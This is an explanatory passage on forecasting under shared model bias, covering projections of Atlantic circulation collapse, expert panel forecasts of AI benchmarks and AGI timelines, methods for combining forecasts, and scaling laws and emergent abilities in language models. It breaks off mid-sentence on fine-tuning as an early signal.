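Bonan and colleagues can explain physically why their predictor should work, which makes a chance correlation less likely. But they acknowledge that their models have the freshwater bias, and that it may distort the relation between depth and weakening that their method depends on. Portmann's variables are more directly related to that bias, so the correction may account for some of it. With 19 variables, though, it is harder to tell whether a relation reflects ocean physics or an artifact of the models.

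The difference matters beyond 2100 because of the 10 Sv warning level. If the circulation starts at 17 Sv, Portmann's range leaves 7.0–9.7 Sv in 2100, entirely below that level, while the range from Bonan and colleagues leaves 9.7–13.9 Sv, almost entirely above it. By the rule that Drijfhout and colleagues inferred from the extended runs, Portmann's range points to an eventual shutdown, but most of the Bonan range doesn't.

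Direct measurements are not yet enough to decide between them. *The AMOC is weakening*, a 2026 opinion paper by Rahmstorf and Caesar, puts the trend at 26°N at −0.8 ± 0.7 Sv per decade and notes that, if it continued, it would reduce the flow to about 10 Sv by 2100. The stated uncertainty in the trend gives a range of about 4 to 16 Sv for that year. They argue that temperature, salinity and other evidence support a longer decline. Whether the circulation has weakened since about 1850 was the most contentious question at the June workshop, but the experts agreed that the record of direct measurements is too short to separate the effect of human emissions from natural variability.

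### What the narrow interval leaves out

Portmann's ± 8% measures the error of the regression across the models. It doesn't cover the error from emissions following another path or from all the models lacking the same process. In an interview for EGU's *Observational constraints help narrowing down uncertainty on the future of the AMOC*, Didier Swingedouw, a co-author of Portmann's, acknowledged that the team's choice of ocean regions was partly subjective and that they may have underestimated the uncertainty in the observations. Choosing the method with the best test score can also make the remaining error look smaller than it is.

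Neither paper gives a probability of collapse, and a simple calculation shows why nobody should infer one from the intervals. The calculation assumes that collapse means a weakening of 80% and that all errors are normally distributed. The last two columns of the table add an unknown shared error with a standard deviation of 10 or 15 percentage points, values chosen only for illustration. For Bonan and colleagues, the table uses the estimate based on RAPID.

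| Forecast | Stated error only | Shared error of 10 points | Shared error of 15 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected models, 32 ± 37% | 1.7% | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| Bonan and colleagues, 30 ± 20% | 0.0015% | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Portmann, 51 ± 8% | below one in 100 million | 0.5% | 3.3% |

Portmann's correction moves the forecast much closer to collapse, but it narrows the interval so much that a collapse by 2100 looks far less likely. Adding the shared error restores most of the lost probability, so the bottom row depends almost entirely on an error that cannot be determined from the models. Normal curves may also be the wrong shape, because a circulation that tips would decline much further than one that responds in proportion to warming.

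Portmann's 51% is the expected loss of flow by 2100, but some news reports took it for the chance of a collapse. Armstrong McKay cites Channel 4 News, which reported a chance of over 50% of a catastrophic slowdown by the end of the century. The Guardian quoted the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf, who put the chance of a shutdown at more than 50%, and this probably made the two figures easier to confuse. Rahmstorf's figure was his own judgement, informed by recent studies, including the extended runs he had helped to analyse. According to Swingedouw, no CMIP6 model shows a full collapse by 2100.

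### Warning signs in sea temperatures

Early-warning signals might avoid the models' shared errors, because researchers can look for them directly in observations. A system close to tipping recovers more slowly from disturbances, which physicists call critical slowing down. Suppose that a fraction $\phi$ of each year's disturbance is still there a year later, and that new random disturbances have variance $s^2$. The system then fluctuates with the variance

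$$\frac{s^2}{1-\phi^2}$$

As recovery slows, $\phi$ rises towards 1, so each year resembles the last more closely and the fluctuations grow. Raising $\phi$ from 0.5 to 0.9 roughly quadruples the variance.

Earlier studies found critical slowing down in an index of sea surface temperatures south of Greenland, which depend partly on heat carried by the circulation. Boers (2026), published in PLOS Climate in October, looked for it in historical simulations from 27 CMIP6 models. No model showed it in the temperature index. Most models also showed no loss of stability in the circulation itself, although some individual runs showed a loss.

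The real record shows the signal and none of the 27 models do, as one would expect if the models were too stable. If the real ocean were exchangeable with the models, the chance that the one record with the signal would be the real one is 1 in 28. That figure overstates how surprising the result is, because researchers found the signal in the real record before they checked the models for it.

Boers also argues that the observed signal probably comes from the circulation, since no other process in the models produces it. This step is weaker because it assumes that the models include every process that could create such a signal, while the reason for the comparison is that they may lack something important. *Regime shifts of AMOC-sea surface temperature relationship* reports that, in simulations with one model, the link between the circulation and the temperature of this region changes as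 the circulation weakens, partly because of how the air and sea exchange heat. A change in the index may therefore reflect that link as well as the circulation's stability.

The experts at the June workshop judged that statistical early warnings were not yet ready for real-world use. They were concerned about false alarms and thought too little can be learned from the statistics without a better understanding of the physics. The study by Boers, published four months later, doesn't resolve either objection. Its results are better evidence about the models than about how close the real circulation is to tipping.

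A physical warning sign might be easier to interpret. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* describes a simulation on a grid fine enough to resolve eddies, in which slowly adding fresh water caused the circulation to collapse. The Gulf Stream off the US coast moved north by 133 km over 392 years, then by another 219 km within two years. Satellites could detect a jump that large. But nobody has yet simulated a collapse driven by feedbacks in any other ocean model this detailed, so nobody knows whether the same warning would appear in other models.

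### Probabilities from single models

Researchers can estimate the probability of a collapse more directly by running a model that needs little computing power many times. *AMOC collapse may already be locked in, new study suggests* (Thorsson, 2026) reports that Philip Holden and colleagues used large ensembles of simulations to estimate the chance that a collapse is already unavoidable. They varied how fast Greenland melts and the year emissions peak, and assumed emissions then fall to net zero over 35 years.

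Simms (2026) reports a 10% probability of collapse if emissions peaked in 2025 and Greenland's ice added 54 mm to sea level by 2100. With 274 mm, which is closer to current projections, the probability was 23%. If the path to net zero began only in 2100, it was 80%. The collapse came an average of 84 years after the point of no return, and around 2060 at the earliest. Ten more years of unabated emissions after that point shortened the average delay to 57 years.

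These are probabilities of the event itself, unlike the shares of CMIP6 models below 10 Sv. But they depend on a single model with a coarse grid of 5° of latitude and longitude. Jonathan Baker of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, told Simms that the model is less sensitive than some others, which may affect the estimates. Tim Lenton, a co-author, thinks a finer grid would, if anything, raise the probabilities.

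A rare-event algorithm needs far fewer runs than an ordinary ensemble to estimate a small probability. It repeatedly stops the runs that move away from the event and copies those that move towards it, then adjusts the probability for this selection. *Assessing the probability of CO₂-driven AMOC transitions using a rare event algorithm* (Cini, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to one model under high emissions. In that model, a collapse was exceptionally unlikely this century (below 1% on the IPCC's scale), but its probability rose to 20% by 2150 and 95% by 2200. The model leaves out Greenland's meltwater, so the true probabilities may be higher.

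The stated probability of a collapse depends heavily on the question. Holden and colleagues estimate when a collapse becomes unavoidable, whereas Cini and colleagues estimate when it happens. A probability below 1% that it happens this century is compatible with a much larger chance that this century's emissions will cause a collapse in the next.

The experts at the June workshop agreed that warming will weaken the circulation, but not on whether it can or will tip under realistic emissions. They considered it plausible that the circulation has more than one stable state, but disputed how likely it is to move from one to another. Their report recommends looking for tipping points by raising carbon dioxide in models instead of adding large amounts of fresh water, as modellers have traditionally done. Fresh water and warming weaken the circulation in different ways, so a collapse caused by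 adding fresh water to a model's North Atlantic may not reveal how close the real circulation is to collapse.

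## Expert panels forecasting AI benchmarks and milestones

Nobody can yet check a forecast of an Atlantic collapse against the outcome, but since 2021 several panels of people have forecast results in artificial intelligence (AI) that are now known. Most of these forecasts concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. The panels have underestimated progress on benchmarks more often than they have overestimated it, and most of their members erred in the same direction.

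A panel is an ensemble of people, each of whom can give a range of outcomes as well as a best guess. The uncertainty in the panel's forecast comes partly from disagreement between people and partly from each person's own doubt. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper on the large LEAP panel, found that each source accounts for roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts. A forecast based only on the spread of best guesses would therefore miss about half of the variance. If the distributions were normal, an outcome with a 0.6% chance would then appear to have a 0.02% chance.

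### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, in which superforecasters predicted the best scores AI systems would achieve by June 2022 on two difficult tests, MMLU and MATH. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record on short-term questions, mostly about world events. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects, and MATH has problems from high-school mathematics contests. The results are on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

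| Test | Best score when the test came out | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | about 7% | about 13% | 50% |

The gain was nearly twice what the superforecasters expected on MMLU and about seven times what they expected on MATH. They had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH than they did, and he had the impression that most of his colleagues expected less than he did.

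In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and encouraged them to try to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* summarises its 2025 report on the first 38 questions to resolve. The table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the AI results that happened. QuALITY is a benchmark that tests whether a system understands long texts.

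| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Discussion may have made some of the forecasts worse. The experts and the superforecasters both expected the most expensive AI training run in 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million, whereas the Planned Obsolescence post predicted that a run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. A reader commented on the post that the experts' forecasts started much higher than the superforecasters' and fell after the two groups talked. If panelists underestimate spending on training, they are likely to underestimate progress on many tests at once.

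### Panels since 2025

LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute also runs, surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, respondents forecast the best score any system would achieve in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is probably "substantially underestimating" progress.

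This miss looks larger in percentages than it was, because the section had only 15 problems, as a reader's comment on the post points out. When LEAP asked the question, the four best models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that no model had solved before. The median expert's forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so it was off by about three.

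LEAP asked about AI progress again in April and May 2026. The median expert expected the length of task that an AI system completes 80% of the time (its 80% time horizon) to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A measurement published before the survey closed had already put it at 3.1 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert also gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To count as AGI, a system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost.

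If AGI arrives this century, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Combined with the 80% probability that AGI arrives this century, the experts' median implies a probability of only about 40% by 2050.

The panelists have also raised their expectations of AI's impact. LEAP asked them twice, nine months apart, where AI would rank by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies' effects on society. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Changes in the panel's membership cannot explain the rise, because both averages cover the same people.

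Other panels did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in one survey were close to the results on four of five benchmarks. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, on which the median was 20 percentage points too low. Based on respondents' reasons, Epoch AI suspects that some expected the test to be hard and didn't extend the existing trend.

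### Milestones and the wording of a question

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has been asking AI researchers since 2016 when AI will reach various milestones. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared two rounds of her survey with what had happened by 2023. The researchers' 2016 predictions were too early for six milestones and too late for six. Their 2022 predictions were much worse, too late for nine milestones and too early for none.

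The count of nine early milestones and no late ones is misleading, because the earliest median date in the 2022 round was 2024 and Alexander was counting in 2023, so no prediction could have been late yet. Eight of the nine are better evidence of a bias, because the researchers had given each of them less than a 10% chance of happening by the time it did. Calibrated forecasters should expect only about three of the 32 milestones ever to arrive that early.

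The wording of a question can also push every answer in the same direction. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article by the Hungarian outlet Portfolio.hu, reports the latest round of the AI Impacts survey, which had 1,580 respondents in late 2024. They gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Averaging more answers to either wording would not close this 56-year gap. Both questions also had the same low response rate, 10%, and the survey probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who publish less often at the conferences and in the journal from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

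With the first wording, the date has moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. People whose forecasts were right on average would have no reason to keep revising them in the same direction, so the trend is some evidence that the earlier dates were too late. But the trend only shows a change in opinion, and nobody knows the true date to check the forecasts against.

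### Errors in the other direction

The same forecasters who underestimated progress on AI benchmarks overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't simply too cautious about new technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50, but the Forecasting Research Institute gives the actual price as $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

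In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, checking where each result fell in the site's predicted distribution. Across all the questions, the results were spread evenly through those distributions, as they should be if the forecasts have no overall bias. But forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Some of these questions are weak evidence about AI, since many of the supercomputers in one ranking mostly run numerical simulations.

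Good benchmark scores may also exaggerate what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares forecasts built on benchmark results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He argues that the forecasts greatly overestimate the length of the research tasks AI can complete in practice. A forecaster can therefore underestimate progress on benchmarks and still overestimate its practical benefit.

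Metaculus's forecast date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026, while LEAP's panelists raised their expectations. As Alexander describes the Metaculus question, a single system has to pass the SAT (a US college admission test), interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games, explain its choices and pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. The date therefore depends on the hardest of these tasks and on someone running the tests.

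The date would also move later without any bad news for AI. If a forecaster gives the event a constant 20% chance each year, the median is always about three years away, so the date moves a year later for every year the event doesn't happen. The people making the forecasts can change too, so *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* follows individuals who have made several forecasts. It notes that three researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved their AGI dates later during 2025, and that two of them moved theirs earlier in 2026. The later Metaculus date is therefore weak evidence against a shared tendency to underestimate benchmark scores.

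### Separating a bias from a single surprise

A few large misses in the same direction may come from a lasting bias or from one surprise that affected several questions. Averaging the misses over many questions reveals a lasting bias only if the surprises on those questions are largely independent. Four questions whose surprises have a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent questions, by the same formula that gives the effective number of members.

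If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen, and the domain experts' would imply 1 in 500. If a single cause decided all four, the chance could be as high as that of the least likely outcome, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The right figure for each group is probably in between. One improvement in language models can raise scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which are all tests of language, but the Olympiad result came later and required much harder mathematics.

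The milestones in the 2022 survey depended on one another even more. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, achieved five of the nine that the researchers missed. Three others, including a poker program's victory over champions in 2019, had already happened when the researchers answered, so those errors were about the past. The nine misses are therefore not nine independent failures to foresee progress.

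A lasting bias should persist after forecasters have seen their earlier misses, and to some extent it has. The superforecasters underestimated MATH and MMLU scores in 2021 and again in 2022, and LEAP's experts underestimated scores on a programming test in late 2025. But Steinhardt, whose 2021 forecasts were poor, predicted the July 2023 scores well. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Forecasts in Epoch AI's survey were also mostly close to the results. The record is evidence that forecasters tend to underestimate benchmark scores, but the size of the error varies too much to justify adding a fixed correction to the next forecast. It is much weaker evidence for moving AGI dates earlier.

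### Giving more weight to people with good records

Forecasters have developed several ways to improve on a plain average of people's opinions. In 2015, David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed weighting people by how much they improve the group's forecast. A person's contribution is the average difference between the group's score with and without them, over many resolved questions. People with negative contributions get no weight, and the others get weights in proportion to their contributions.

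This differs from rewarding individual accuracy, because someone who always repeats the group's average may be very accurate but contributes nothing, whereas a less accurate person with separate information can contribute a lot. The method can therefore reduce the influence of people who share the same errors if other members don't share them and can be identified from past questions, but it cannot remove an underestimate that everyone shares.

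A track record from a period without the rare event can also mislead, as with the COVID-19 models. Nuño Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. Until it happens, a forecaster who says 0% has a better record than one who correctly says 2%. The chance of 20 years without the catastrophe is 67%, so the worse forecaster will probably still be ahead after two decades. Even when it happens, the better forecaster's Brier score for that year is only slightly better, at 0.96 compared with 1.

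### When extremizing helps and when it hurts

Averages of probability forecasts are often too close to 50% because each forecaster knows only part of the evidence. Suppose five forecasters start from 50% and each finds a different, independent clue that doubles the odds of an event. Each says 67%, so the average is also 67%. Someone who knew all five clues would multiply the odds by 32 and say 97%. If all five had found the same clue, 67% would be right.

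Ville Satopää and colleagues proposed a correction in 2014. They average the forecasters' log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and multiply the result by a factor $a$, which they estimate from past questions. If $p$ is the probability that corresponds to the average log-odds, the extremized probability is

$$\frac{p^a}{p^a+(1-p)^a}$$

The right factor depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. In the example, it is 5 when everyone has a different clue and 1 when everyone has the same one. Metaculus extremizes its combined forecast and weights people by past performance.

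A little evidence supports extremizing forecasts about AI. In an earlier set of 23 resolved yes-or-no questions, Prieto found signs that the forecasters had been underconfident. His estimate implies that the best extremizing factor would have been about 2, but the 95% interval runs from about 1, which means no correction, to about 7.

Extremizing by a factor of 2 turns a forecast of 10% into 1.2%. If the true probability is 1%, the new forecast is much more accurate. But if the forecasters share a bias and the true probability is 30%, extremizing makes the forecast worse, raising its expected Brier score from 0.04 above the best possible score to 0.08 above it. The same factor would have lowered the domain experts' probability in the Olympiad forecasts from 8.6% to 0.9% and the superforecasters' from 2.3% to 0.06%.

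Extremizing can move the forecast of a rare event in the wrong direction even if no forecaster is biased, because it pushes probabilities away from 50% when the forecasters may have started from a different probability. Suppose two people start from a base rate of 2%, and each finds an independent clue that raises their estimate to 10%. Combining both clues gives 38%, but doubling the log-odds of their average gives 1.2%. Doubling lowers the estimate because 10% is below 50%, even though both clues were evidence for the event.

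An unknown error shared by the panelists requires the opposite correction, which moves the forecast toward 50%. For example, halving the log-odds turns 10% into 25%. A forecaster who suspects that the panelists have separate evidence but also share an error has to judge which effect is larger. Past questions can settle this only if the shared error on them was similar to the one on the current question.

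### Correcting for information that everyone has

When people share some of their evidence, a plain average counts it too heavily. Asa Palley and Jack Soll proposed a remedy in 2019 that doesn't require a track record. Each person gives an estimate and also predicts the average of the other people's estimates. If $\bar{x}$ is the average estimate and $\bar{z}$ is the average prediction of what others will say, the simplest version of their correction is

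$$\bar{x} + (\bar{x}-\bar{z})$$

Suppose a benchmark score will turn out to be 40%. Everyone on the panel has read the same report, which suggests 20%, and has private evidence that averages 40% across the panel. They weight the two equally, so their estimates average 30%. They also predict what the others will say. They know the others have read the report, but can only use their own estimate to guess the others' private evidence, so their predictions average 25%, halfway between 20% and 30%. The correction adds the 5-point gap between the average estimate and the average prediction to the forecast, raising it from 30% to 35%. Dividing the gap by the weight on private evidence, here one half, before adding it would give the correct 40%, but in practice nobody knows that weight.

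The method fails if the panelists' private evidence is wrong in the same way as the report. If both suggest 20%, panelists estimate 20% and expect others to say 20%, so the method makes no correction. It can give more weight to evidence that the average underweights, but only if someone on the panel has that evidence.

In one LEAP question, panelists predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The average expert said 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented this figure as an ordinary probability and corrected it after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. These answers can't be used for Palley and Soll's method, which needs predictions of what the others estimate now.

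### Does general skill carry over to AI?

The tournament gives little reason to expect that weighting people by their general forecasting record would improve forecasts of jumps in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute had selected the superforecasters for past accuracy, yet they gave all four AI outcomes lower probabilities than the domain experts did. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Institute also found almost no relation between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks.

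Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a similar order among forecasting groups over the following years. He scored 18 months of forecasts and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Because optimism also helps these leaders raise money, their good record in one period is weak evidence that their next forecasts will be accurate.

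Superforecasters may no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do. In LEAP's 2026 survey, superforecasters expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, while experts expected it by 2030. Anyone who had given superforecasters less weight because of their 2022 forecasts would have discounted the group that now expected faster progress. Weighted COVID-19 ensembles had a similar problem when they relied on the best recent model just as its accuracy collapsed.

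Good forecasters also disagree about AI. Sempere notes that his own group, Samotsvety, expected more dramatic change from AI than the superforecasters the Institute chose for its tournament. A panel's forecast can therefore depend on which skilled people its organisers recruit. Choosing people who already expect rapid progress is also risky. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports growing alarm among well-known AI safety researchers but describes them as "a small world", so their agreement may also reflect shared assumptions.

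Even a combined forecast from people with good records does less well on AI. Alexander describes an analysis that compared Metaculus forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before. The forecasts beat the formula by 1.25 points on average, but by only 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI. The AI questions may have been harder, or Metaculus users may know less about AI than about other subjects.

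These comparisons are between groups or between subjects. A more direct test would correlate the same people's accuracy on AI with their accuracy on other subjects, but it would need far more resolved AI questions than the tournament has produced. If each event in a set has a true probability of 25%, and one forecaster says 25% while another says 10%, it takes about 32 independent events, on average, before the outcomes favour the first by 20 to 1. Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved, and most of those are about other subjects. The next large group is due to resolve in 2030.

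## Scaling curves and sudden gains in AI capability

Some of the panelists who underestimated AI benchmark scores had failed to extend an existing trend. Other forecasters rely almost entirely on extending trends. They train small models or collect published ones, plot the scores against model size, and extend the curve to larger models. This works very well for some quantities but badly for abilities that appear suddenly, and curves fitted by different people tend to miss those abilities together.

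### Extending a curve from small models

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. At a loss of 2, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most widely used formula for how the loss falls as models grow:

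$$L(N,D) = e + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the constants from small models. They often combine $N$ and $D$ into compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

Forecasters usually care about a score on some task, so they need a second curve from loss to score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, describe the best case, in which the score is roughly

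$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

where $x$ is the loss on text the model has not seen. The forecaster fits the constants to small models and reads off the score at the loss expected of a large one.

Several such curves form an ensemble, but they often use the same formula, the same test and the same range of models, so any error in those choices is a shared bias. Refitting the curve to resampled data gives error bars, but these only measure how precisely the data from small models determine the curve's constants. They leave out the chance that larger models follow a different curve.

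That chance is substantial. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, showed no trend, were very noisy, or stayed low and then rose sharply.

Scores on the same task can also follow different trends in different studies. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores followed a clean curve in one study and went up and down in the other. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. The 39% figure therefore describes one experimental setup and may not hold for others. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledge that the two studies may share biases they missed.

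Curves based on compute share another weakness in that they leave out what developers do after the main training run. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this later training often brings out abilities a model already had, so models with similar compute can differ widely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* tries one possible remedy, which is to stop imposing a fixed formula, but still describes reliable prediction of task scores as a challenge.

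### The dispute over sudden gains

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and gives dozens of examples. On three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the scores jumped. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion parameters, with about five times as much compute as GPT-3 had needed. Forecasters therefore can't infer where one family of models will cross a threshold just from where another did.

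One of their examples shows how easily people misread a run of failures. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing at 540 billion parameters, without any major change in design.

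In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of these jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and an answer counts only when all $L$ tokens are right, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L$$

The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues say this assumption is false but close enough to reproduce the shape of the reported jumps. The table applies the formula to an answer with 20 steps.

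| Accuracy on each step | Answers with all 20 steps correct |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Steady improvement can look sudden when only final answers are scored. On a task with about 20 independent steps that must all be right, a model whose accuracy on each step rises steadily from 80% to 95% goes from almost never getting the final answer right to getting it right about a third of the time.

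Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted how many digits were wrong, the jump became a smooth improvement. Even the small models scored above chance on the original strict score once they were given many more test questions. The researchers also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. One requires an exact match to the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the model's most probable choice is correct.

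The second score can produce a jump even when an answer has only one step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it using a hidden score $Z$ and a cutoff $\tau$, so the benchmark score is the probability that $Z > \tau$. Suppose the average of $Z$ rises by 1 with every tenfold increase in compute, and $Z$ varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the cutoff is 3, the benchmark score rises from 2% to 50% to 98% as the average rises from 2 to 3 to 4.

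Wei and colleagues had raised the scoring explanation themselves. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models assigned more probability to the right answers even while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, and later tests support them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, by the probability they gave the correct option and by the Brier score. Both measures are continuous, and both started to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain value.

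*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous scores and inside models during a single training run. It remains unclear which jumps in behavior reflect a change in how the model works.

### Why a smooth curve still leaves the threshold uncertain

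Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right that the underlying skill improves smoothly on a given task, a person who needs the whole answer to be correct still faces a threshold. In the 20-step example, a model gets half its answers right when its accuracy per step reaches 96.6%. If a forecaster expects 95% per step from the next model and is off by up to 2 points, the share of correct answers could be anywhere from 23% to 54%. With 95% accuracy per step, that share drops from 36% to 13% if the task turns out to need 40 steps instead of 20.

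The formula $p^L$ also assumes that errors are independent. If a model's errors cluster in a few hard questions, it gets more answers entirely right than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, a model with 80% accuracy per step makes all its errors on 20% of the questions and gets the other 80% entirely right, while the formula predicts 1%. When errors cluster, forecasters who all use $p^L$ will therefore all predict that the ability will arrive later than it does.

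Suppose a task takes 20 steps, all of which must be correct, and three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% per step. Their scores on finished answers are 0.004%, 0.08% and 1.2%, and a straight line through those scores predicts 1.6% for the next model. If that model reaches 90% per step, it will score 12%. Ten forecasters who fit this line will agree almost perfectly, and their forecasts will all be too low by a factor of nearly eight. A small test may give them even less information, because a model with a true score of 1.2% has a 56% chance of getting none of 50 questions right.

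Ege Erdil, an economist who studies AI trends, thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do a little, but that it leads forecasters to underestimate progress on tasks AI can't do at all (*What AI can currently do is not the story*, 2025). His example is a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which didn't mention programming, mathematics or image generation.

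Erdil would start from how much computation and data the human brain needs to learn such tasks. This evidence is independent of the ensemble of curves, so it need not share the curves' bias. But it is very imprecise, because his estimate of the computation needed to find a good enough learning algorithm spans at least 15 orders of magnitude.

### Finer scores and curves across many models

The simplest way to predict a jump is to score each step. In the example above, a forecaster with the scores per step would have extended 60%, 70% and 80% to 90% and correctly predicted 12%. This requires a task with steps that can be scored separately and a known relation between the steps and the final answer. Wei and colleagues could see the small models improving on their six tasks, but that didn't let them predict the model size at which the scores would jump.

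Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, fitted curves across published models to get far more data points than a single family offers. They used the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard tests. Three weighted sums of these scores accounted for about 97% of the variance between models, and the first sum, roughly general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Forecasters who misjudge the growth of general ability will therefore miss on most of these tests in the same direction. Within a family, the first sum rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Ruan and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict the score on a new task from the three sums.

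Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, and tested them on 30 larger ones. For four tasks on Wei's list of emergent abilities, the curves often predicted where scores would start to rise sharply, even when the models used for fitting scored barely above chance. Curves based on compute alone did much worse. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and had checked them against 20 newer models by September. The predictions were accurate, including for Llama 3.1 405B. Because the curves were published before this test, the result is much better evidence than a good fit to old data.

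The method has important limits for forecasting when a threshold will be crossed. To predict how a new model will do on a hard task, Ruan and colleagues need its scores on the standard tests, so somebody must already have trained it. For two arithmetic tasks, they also had to lower the compute cutoff to a quarter of its usual value to make the test harder, because too many of the models used for fitting were already near perfect. That was reasonable, but a real forecaster doesn't know where the jump is, so can't place the cutoff just before it.

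### Fine-tuning as an early signal

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on examples of one task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuned models rise above chance at a higher loss than models that only see a few examples in the prompt. In other words, fine-tuning makes the jump happen in weaker models. They described the score as

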